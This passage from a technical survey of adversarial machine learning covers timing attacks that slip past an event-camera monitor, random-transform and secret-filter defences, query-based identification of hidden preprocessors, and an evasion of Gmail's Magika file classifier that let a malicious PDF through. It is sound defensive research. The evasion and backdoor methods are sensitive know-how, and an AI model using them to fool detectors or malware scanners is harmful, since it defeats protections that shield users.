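0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 3, 0,

and the total is still 6. The proof for the general case is just as short. Moving an event within a window lowers one term of the window's sum by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sum changes by −1 + 1 = 0. No other window changes. Any number of such moves therefore leaves every count exactly as it was. The monitor receives the same input as before, so no detector that uses only these counts can tell the two recordings apart.

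Dipu and colleagues call the set of all changes that a monitor cannot detect its blind space. If the sum of eight counts must stay fixed, the counts can still change in seven independent directions, so the blind fraction is 7/8, or 87.5%. This fraction does not measure the attack's success rate or the share of events that an attacker can move. It also overstates the attacker's freedom, because event counts must be whole numbers and cannot be negative.

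The blind space helps an attacker only if the classifier uses finer timing than the monitor, so Dipu and colleagues gave their classifiers all 160 fine bins of each gesture and gave the monitor 20 windows of eight bins. On average, a bin lasts about 42 milliseconds and a window lasts about a third of a second.

The Null attack computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the event count in every fine bin. It estimates how much moving an event would raise the loss by subtracting the gradient at the origin from the gradient at the destination. If the gradient is −0.2 at the origin and 0.5 at the destination, the move should raise the loss by about 0.7. Null makes the best moves within each window, recomputes the gradient from time to time and moves at most 10% of the events.

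The table gives success rates on DVS-Gesture, averaged over three training runs. The random attack moves events by similar or identical amounts but chooses them at random.

| Classifier | Null | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional spiking network | 81.56% | 0.56% |
| Residual spiking network | 34.06% | 0.82% |
| Transformer | 50.96% | 1.08% |
| Recurrent network (not spiking) | 98.67% | 2.21% |

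None of these attacks changed the monitor's counts. A second search method, based on PGD, succeeded 84.50% of the time against the convolutional spiking network under the same restriction, so the result does not depend on Null's search. The success rate varied with the dataset, and on N-MNIST, with the same budget, Null succeeded 61.23% of the time against a recurrent network but only 4.11% against a convolutional spiking one.

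Dipu and colleagues also trained a classifier that received only the 20 window counts. Its clean accuracy on gestures was 93.81%, compared with about 90% for the convolutional spiking network and 85.48% for the recurrent one. Null could not change its output. On this dataset, a defender could therefore avoid the problem by classifying from the coarse counts, without losing accuracy. To change the output, an attacker would have to move events between windows, which a monitor that counts events per window could in principle detect.

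### Adding shifted windows

A monitor can also count events in a second set of windows that starts a few bins later. If the first window covers bins 1 to 8 and a shifted one covers bins 5 to 12, moving an event from bin 2 to bin 7 leaves the first count unchanged but raises the second by 1. Whether a change is hidden therefore depends on the monitor as well as the attack. Dipu and colleagues call this observer-relative stealth.

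In further runs, Null had to preserve the counts in two or three sets of windows. Each extra set adds one fixed sum for every eight bins, so the blind fraction falls from 7/8 to 6/8 and then 5/8. Extra sets also limit how far the attacker can move an event. When the extra sets are shifted by two and four bins, the window boundaries cut every eight bins into pieces of two, two and four, and an event moved on its own has to stay within its piece.

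| Windows with fixed counts | Blind fraction | Longest hidden move | Success, convolutional | Success, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 87.5% | 7 bins | 74.9% | 38.0% |
| Plus a set shifted by 2 bins | 75.0% | 5 bins | 61.9% | 29.5% |
| Plus a set shifted by 4 bins | 62.5% | 3 bins | 37.2% | 20.7% |

The first row gives 74.9% for the convolutional network, while the main result for the same attack was 81.56%. The main result is an average over three separately trained networks, but the test with shifted windows used only the first of them. The other two must have averaged about 85%, so the first network was harder to fool than the others. The fall from 74.9% to 37.2% was measured only on that network.

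The recurrent network gained almost nothing from the extra windows. In another test, each event could move by only one fine bin, and Null still fooled the network 98.7% of the time. The monitor could stop such short moves only if its windows had boundaries between almost all the fine bins, which would give it nearly the same information as the classifier.

### Random windows

An attacker can plan around a monitor's windows if their widths are fixed, but not if the monitor draws them at random for each recording. When Dipu and colleagues recounted the events in the Null recordings using random windows, the counts differed from those of the clean recordings in about 97.5% of the draws.

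This shows that counts in random windows reveal the change, but a monitor must also recognise it as an attack. In deployment, the monitor has no clean copy to compare against, and counts vary widely between ordinary recordings. In the paper's own detector test, Yu and colleagues' attack and an unrestricted retiming attack both changed the monitor's fixed-window counts. A detector set to reject about 5% of clean recordings still missed nearly all the attacked ones, and the two attacks fooled the classifier undetected on 98.6% and 92.4% of recordings, respectively.

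Detection worked much better in a simulation where the researchers varied the rate of events in a regular rhythm and gave the detector both the rhythm's frequency and the random widths. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks an attacked stream above a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.97 when widths varied by up to 25% and 0.999 when they varied by up to 40%. A detector without the widths scored about 0.5. Null's moves have no single known frequency, so these scores may not hold for real attacks.

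The attacks in the 97.5% test were also made for fixed windows. An attacker who expected random windows could favour short moves. If windows are about eight bins wide, a one-bin move crosses a boundary about one time in eight. With thousands of moves, some would still cross, but the counts would change much less. Dipu and colleagues did not test such an attack and do not present random windows as a complete defence.

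Finer counting did catch a cruder kind of retiming. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, which makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. The most drastic version of the trigger squeezes all of a recording's events into one of 16 time bins. On N-MNIST, applying it to 59 training recordings of the target digit, without changing their labels, was enough for a 100% success rate.

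A check that adds up each pixel's events over the whole recording cannot detect this trigger, because the totals stay the same. Riaño and colleagues measured the share of all events that fell in each bin, which exposed the triggers they tested. Null would be much harder to catch this way, because it moves at most a tenth of the events and keeps each one inside a short window.

### Adversarial training on timing

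Instead of filtering events, a defender can train the network on retimed recordings. Yu and colleagues trained VGGSNN this way on DVS-Gesture, using attacks with a total shift of up to 8,000 bins. The table shows accuracy on integer grids. For ordinary training, accuracy under attack is calculated from the clean accuracy and the attack's success rates.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Timing-aware training |
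|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| B1 = 2,000 | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| B1 = 4,000 | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| B1 = 8,000 | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| B∞ = 3 | 14.2% | 43.4% |

Timing-aware training lowers clean accuracy by 26 points. It helps against strong attacks, but the ordinary network is more accurate under the two weakest attacks in the table because its clean accuracy is much higher. Averaged over all nine budgets in the paper, the training raises accuracy under attack from about 46% to 55%.

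The trade-off is far worse on binary grids, where clean accuracy fell from 95.14% to 48.26% and accuracy at B1 = 8,000 rose only from 1.4% to 6.25%. Training against all three budgets together, by averaging their losses, did not help either. On integer grids, it left clean accuracy at 37.50%, and the average attack success rate was slightly higher than for the network in the table.

To save time, the researchers used the soft shift for most of the training attack and applied the strict projection only at the end. Their ablation shows that this weakens the attack, so the network trained on easier examples than it faced in the test. A stronger training attack might improve robustness but could also reduce clean accuracy further.

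Adversarial training has also had mixed results against attacks that add or remove events. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) introduced SpikeFool, which searches for the fewest events to add or remove. Adversarial training raised the median number of changes SpikeFool needed from 438 to 1,434, but lowered clean accuracy from 79.23% to 75.27%. With no limit on the number of changes, SpikeFool still succeeded 97.65% of the time.

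### From recorded data to a physical sensor

Nobody appears to have carried out a timing-only attack through a physical event camera. Yu and colleagues' attack shifts events by amounts that are hard to explain as ordinary jitter, although they argue that it is realistic because real cameras report times with some jitter and delay. An N-MNIST recording lasts about 300 milliseconds, so if the ten bins are equal, the smallest possible shift is 30 milliseconds, while event cameras record times to the microsecond. When Dipu and colleagues ran the same attack on gestures, it moved events by 277 milliseconds on average, compared with 180 for Null.

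Delaying chosen events by chosen amounts seems to require access to the data after it leaves the sensor. An attacker with this access could alter stored recordings or the software between the camera and the classifier. Dipu and colleagues describe their threat model this way and do not claim a physical attack. Someone who can only move or flash things in front of the camera will usually also create new events.

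Other digital attacks also change more than timing. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) describes an early method that shifts and adds events. In *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) move existing events in space and time, and do not claim that a sensor could produce the result. In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) attack raw event streams without knowing in advance how much of the stream the network will receive before producing an output.

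Büchel and colleagues ran SpikeFool's output on a commercial chip built for spiking networks. The attack succeeded on 88.05% of 777 gesture recordings, compared with 93.28% in simulation. The chip has a built-in event sensor, but the researchers bypassed it and fed in recorded events with the false ones already added. The chip still dropped some events when too many arrived at once. This particularly affected a patch meant to make the network classify gestures as "arm roll", whose success rate fell from 63.6% in simulation to 5.0% on the chip.

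*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on the scene itself, in which printed textures on clothing hide the wearer from a detector. The clothing changes which events the camera produces, so a filter that counts events could respond to it but not to a pure retiming attack.

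## Random and secret filters: denying the attacker knowledge of the defence

Most of the attacks described so far depend on knowing something about the filter, such as the threshold of the Mask Filter, the pixels a scaler reads or the table JPEG uses. A defender can try to withhold that knowledge by drawing a new filter at random for every input, so that even an attacker who knows the design cannot predict the next draw. Alternatively, the defender can use one fixed filter and keep its details secret.

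### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many weak filters into one defence, BaRT. It has 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes. For each image, BaRT randomly chooses several transformations, their order and their settings (*Beware the Black-Box*, 2020). Ten transformations can be applied in more than 3.6 million orders, even before their settings vary.

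NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* acknowledges that each of its transformations is weak, and defeats every one separately. It then attacks the whole barrage with PGD, averaging each step over 40 random draws (EOT) and using BPDA to approximate gradients. In its tests, an undefended ResNet-50 had 76% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 0% under attack. With ten transformations, the network had 65% accuracy on clean pictures and 36% under attack. Attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class never succeeded against the defended network.

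Raff and colleagues described this as up to a 24-fold improvement on earlier work. The ratio is large mainly because the baseline, an adversarially trained network, scored only 1.5% under attack.

The designers argued that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations. Their evidence was that successive PGD steps against ten transformations went in almost unrelated directions, but wrong or very noisy gradients would also cause this.

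### Better gradients for BaRT

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the gradients were the problem. They rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release the code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. All the attacks in the table used 40 PGD steps and differed only in the gradients they used for the transformations.

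| Gradients used | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly from networks trained to imitate the transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| True gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

BaRT's designers had used the imitation networks, which did worse than the identity function. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels at most 11 places away, so they cannot reproduce a zoom that crops 50 columns from the left of a picture and moves the pixels 50 columns in to the new left edge. The networks were also trained on unaltered pictures, but in the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. One bad approximation in a chain of ten can spoil the whole gradient.

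Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could from 33 transformations. They replaced the transformations that lacked usable gradients with smooth versions and tuned the settings automatically. Their new attack reduced this defence's accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% under ordinary PGD with EOT.

The new attack works mainly by making the gradient vary less from draw to draw. In a simplified setting, the error of a gradient search after T steps shrinks in proportion to

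1/T + s/√T,

where s measures how much the gradient varies. Once the second term dominates, halving s gives the same accuracy in a quarter of the steps.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes the gradients vary widely between draws. With two classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 99% on one draw and 50% on another, the gradient with respect to the model's scores is 50 times as large on the second draw. The new attack instead averages the scores over the draws, so that each draw counts equally, and raises the highest wrong score relative to the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it uses momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. With the momentum method alone, accuracy fell to 23%. With the new loss and the shortcut weighting but no momentum, it fell to 51%.

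The 6.34% figure is for the rebuilt defence. The lowest figure for BaRT itself is 25.24%, which is probably still too high because the new attack needed more than a thousand steps to level off and the BaRT test stopped at 40. On CIFAR-10, the new attack gained much less, lowering accuracy from 33.83% to 29.91%. Ordinary adversarial training did better than the random defence on both datasets, with 37.10% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.30% on CIFAR-10.

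### What randomness adds to a classifier

Many random filters have so little randomness that a standard attack can beat them. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attacks on five earlier random defences, but used one random draw of the filter per step instead of averaging over several. With smaller steps or more of them where necessary, plain PGD still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of inputs. Against the resize-and-pad filter, it needed 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the original attack. PGD takes many small steps, each with a new draw, so it averages over the filter's randomness anyway.

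A more random filter creates a different problem for the defender. It damages clean pictures, so the defender has to train the classifier to tolerate it, and a classifier that tolerates the filter perfectly behaves as if there were no filter. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a small model. The input is one number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and, in this example, standard deviation 1. If the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

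| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and by that measure the defence appears to help. Robust accuracy, which counts those inputs, falls. Adjusting the classifier and taking a majority vote restores clean accuracy, but also the original vulnerability. Tests on Imagenette with up to six BaRT transformations showed the same pattern. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%.

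### Identifying an unknown filter

A fixed secret filter can considerably hinder a black-box attacker. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this effect on attackers who see only the system's final label, in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. The table gives the average L2 perturbation that the HopSkipJump attack needed to make an ImageNet classifier give any wrong label.

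| Filter | Attack ignores the filter | Attack fitted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling, same sizes | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Ignoring nearest-neighbour scaling makes the perturbation about 4.5 times as long. This is close to the shrink factor of 4.6, as earlier results on scaler-aware attacks would suggest. More queries do not make up for this. In a test with a related attack, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the filter never matched the filter-aware one.

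To get past cropping and scaling, an attacker who knows the filter shrinks the picture, runs an ordinary attack at the small size, and then computes the smallest change to the large picture that makes it shrink to the altered small one. For rounding and JPEG, the attacker passes each query through the filter before sending it, so that the random changes tested are ones that survive filtering. JPEG at quality 60 made the system easier to fool than the classifier alone, probably because small changes can push values over a rounding boundary. Learned compression kept more of its effect when the attacker knew about it.

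Sitawarin and colleagues identify the filter by guess and check. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but get different labels. Both pictures are so close to the classifier's boundary that almost any further change is likely to flip at least one label. To test a guess, the attacker then makes changes that the suspected filter would erase completely.

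Suppose the attacker suspects that the system crops 16 pixels from every edge. To test this, they repaint that border in both pictures. If the system crops at least 16 pixels, the classifier receives the same input as before and the labels cannot change. If it crops less, some of the repainted pixels reach the classifier and a label will probably change. The attacker then uses a binary search to find the widest border they can repaint without changing either label.

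The researchers tried this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, ten for each kind of filter. Identification took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality and 49 for scaling to one of the usual sizes. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, it took 632. The attacker needs to identify the filter only once and can then attack any number of pictures. Over a thousand pictures, 632 queries add less than one per picture.

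The method works only if the real filter is on the attacker's list of guesses and the system always gives the same answer to the same input. A random filter should disrupt the test, because the two pictures are so close to the boundary that the randomness alone would change their labels between queries.

The number of queries may also understate the attacker's difficulty. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, 2023) points out that a user can face limits or a suspended account after a security system flags a query as harmful. If the boundary separates allowed from forbidden content, one picture in each of the attacker's pairs is on the forbidden side, so perhaps half of the checks would be flagged.

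Some defences instead mislead the attacker through the system's answers. One, AAA, distorts the confidence scores so that progress can look like failure. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) cut AAA's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with an attack that switched between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever progress stopped. Their replacement for AAA makes the scores more confusing but leaves the labels unchanged, so it doesn't protect against attacks that use only labels.

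### Hidden offsets in Gmail's file classifier

Google faced the question of secrecy with Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to choose which specialised malware scanner checks an attachment. If an attacker can make a malicious PDF look like another kind of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that does not recognise PDF malware.

Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file, 1,536 in total. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running the same model Google had published, which gave attackers full white-box access. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change, then tried different values for them. On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time without breaking the file.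 With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had to remove the file's extension first, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner.

The researchers then tested ways to make the private model differ from the public one. The attacker could train substitute models on similar files but did not have the private model. Retraining the same design from a different random start reduced the attack's success rate to 35% with ten changed bytes. However, attacks that fooled several substitutes at once reversed most of that reduction.

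Next they hid the offsets, the positions where the model starts reading. The private model still took 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but each part could move by up to a few hundred bytes and have a different length. Suppose the attacker changes bytes 100 and 300 of a file, expecting the model to start at byte 0. If the model starts at byte 200, it never reads the change at byte 100, and it receives the change at byte 300 at position 100 of its input. When the attacker used only one substitute model, hiding the offsets made attacks transfer much less often.

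An attacker who knew the scheme but not the offsets could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitute models with randomly chosen offsets and looked for changes that fooled them all, which raised the success rate above 90%. If each of the three offsets had 400 possible values, there would be 64 million combinations, and 4,096 models would cover only a tiny share of them. Changes that work for most of the plausible offsets are evidently enough, even if no substitute has the exact ones.

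The attacker reduced the computing needed by first probing the private model. They sent it files with their contents shifted by different amounts and used its classifications to narrow down the hidden offsets. They then trained substitutes only for the likely offsets. This still took more computing than attacking a model without hidden offsets.

Google deployed a stronger secret instead of hidden offsets. Nasr and colleagues designed it to scramble the model's input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The filter splits the 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block separately. Identical blocks match each other after scrambling, so a model trained on scrambled files can still learn to recognise common headers. More rounds would hide more from the attacker, but they lowered accuracy sharply. One round adds less than a microsecond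 per file.

With 512 substitutes trained on different keys, an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. This is much better than the undefended model, but it isn't an even comparison with hidden offsets, because the attack on hidden offsets used up to eight times as many substitutes. There are also far more possible keys than offsets, so a larger ensemble might not help the attacker as much against keys.

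The guess-and-check method would be of little use here because it relies on changes that the filter erases. AES is reversible, so every change to a block changes the scrambled block. But an attacker can still search for an evasive file by trial and error without the key. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the private model directly works better than transferring attacks from substitute models, and that large random changes can also fool it.

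### Public noise and a proof

Randomised smoothing also adds randomness to the input, but its protection does not depend on secrecy or on how well an attacker can compute gradients. In the version from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of a picture and returns the classifier's most common answer.

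Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most common. The answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

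With two classes, the proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p_A. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most from this has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of giving the original answer falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75. At a length of 0.64 the probability reaches 0.5, and the majority could change. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as high a probability at each length, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows σ, the model and the whole procedure.

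The certified perturbations are small. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, an L2 length of 0.64 allows a change of only about 0.4/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly over all the values. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of about 12. The cost in accuracy is also high. An ordinary ResNet-50 has about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, while the smoothed versions scored as follows:

| L2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
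|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture in 2019 and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the largest radius this test can certify is about 3.8σ.

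Classifying without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker could make it decline far more often by causing close votes, even with changes within the certified radius.

### How long a secret lasts

Keeping the filter secret delays an attack but does not prevent it when there are few plausible filters, the attacker can test guesses, and a correct guess stays useful. A service that always scales pictures to the same size meets all three conditions, and an attacker can remove the protection with a few dozen queries. Replacing the filter would force the attacker to repeat the search, but most services keep the same filter for as long as they use the model.

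Hidden offsets last longer because the attacker has to train thousands of models or probe the system first. Changing the offsets regularly would have limited benefit, because the 4,096 substitute models already cover randomly chosen offsets and the same ensemble should work against any new ones from the same range. The defender would also have to retrain the private model after each change.

The AES key makes transferred attacks more difficult, because substitutes trained on other keys reveal little about the private model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a legitimate secret should also be easy to replace after a leak, but replacing this key would require retraining the model, which was trained on files scrambled with it. The key's protection also depends on how many files an attacker can submit before Gmail detects the attack, which the transfer tests did not measure.

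A filter that makes new random choices each time it runs has no fixed secret for an attacker to steal, whether it randomises image transformations or the time windows of an event-camera monitor. Against an attacker with white-box access, this randomness mostly makes each attack slower. A thousand-step attack on the rebuilt random defence, with ten draws per step, requires 10,000 gradient computations per picture. That may deter someone who wants to alter millions of pictures, but not someone who needs only one. Randomness is a greater obstacle for an attacker limited to a few queries, because varying answers make it hard to tell which changes are working. Gao and colleagues expect random filters to help most in that case, unless the attacker can identify the set of possible filters and average over it on their own computer.
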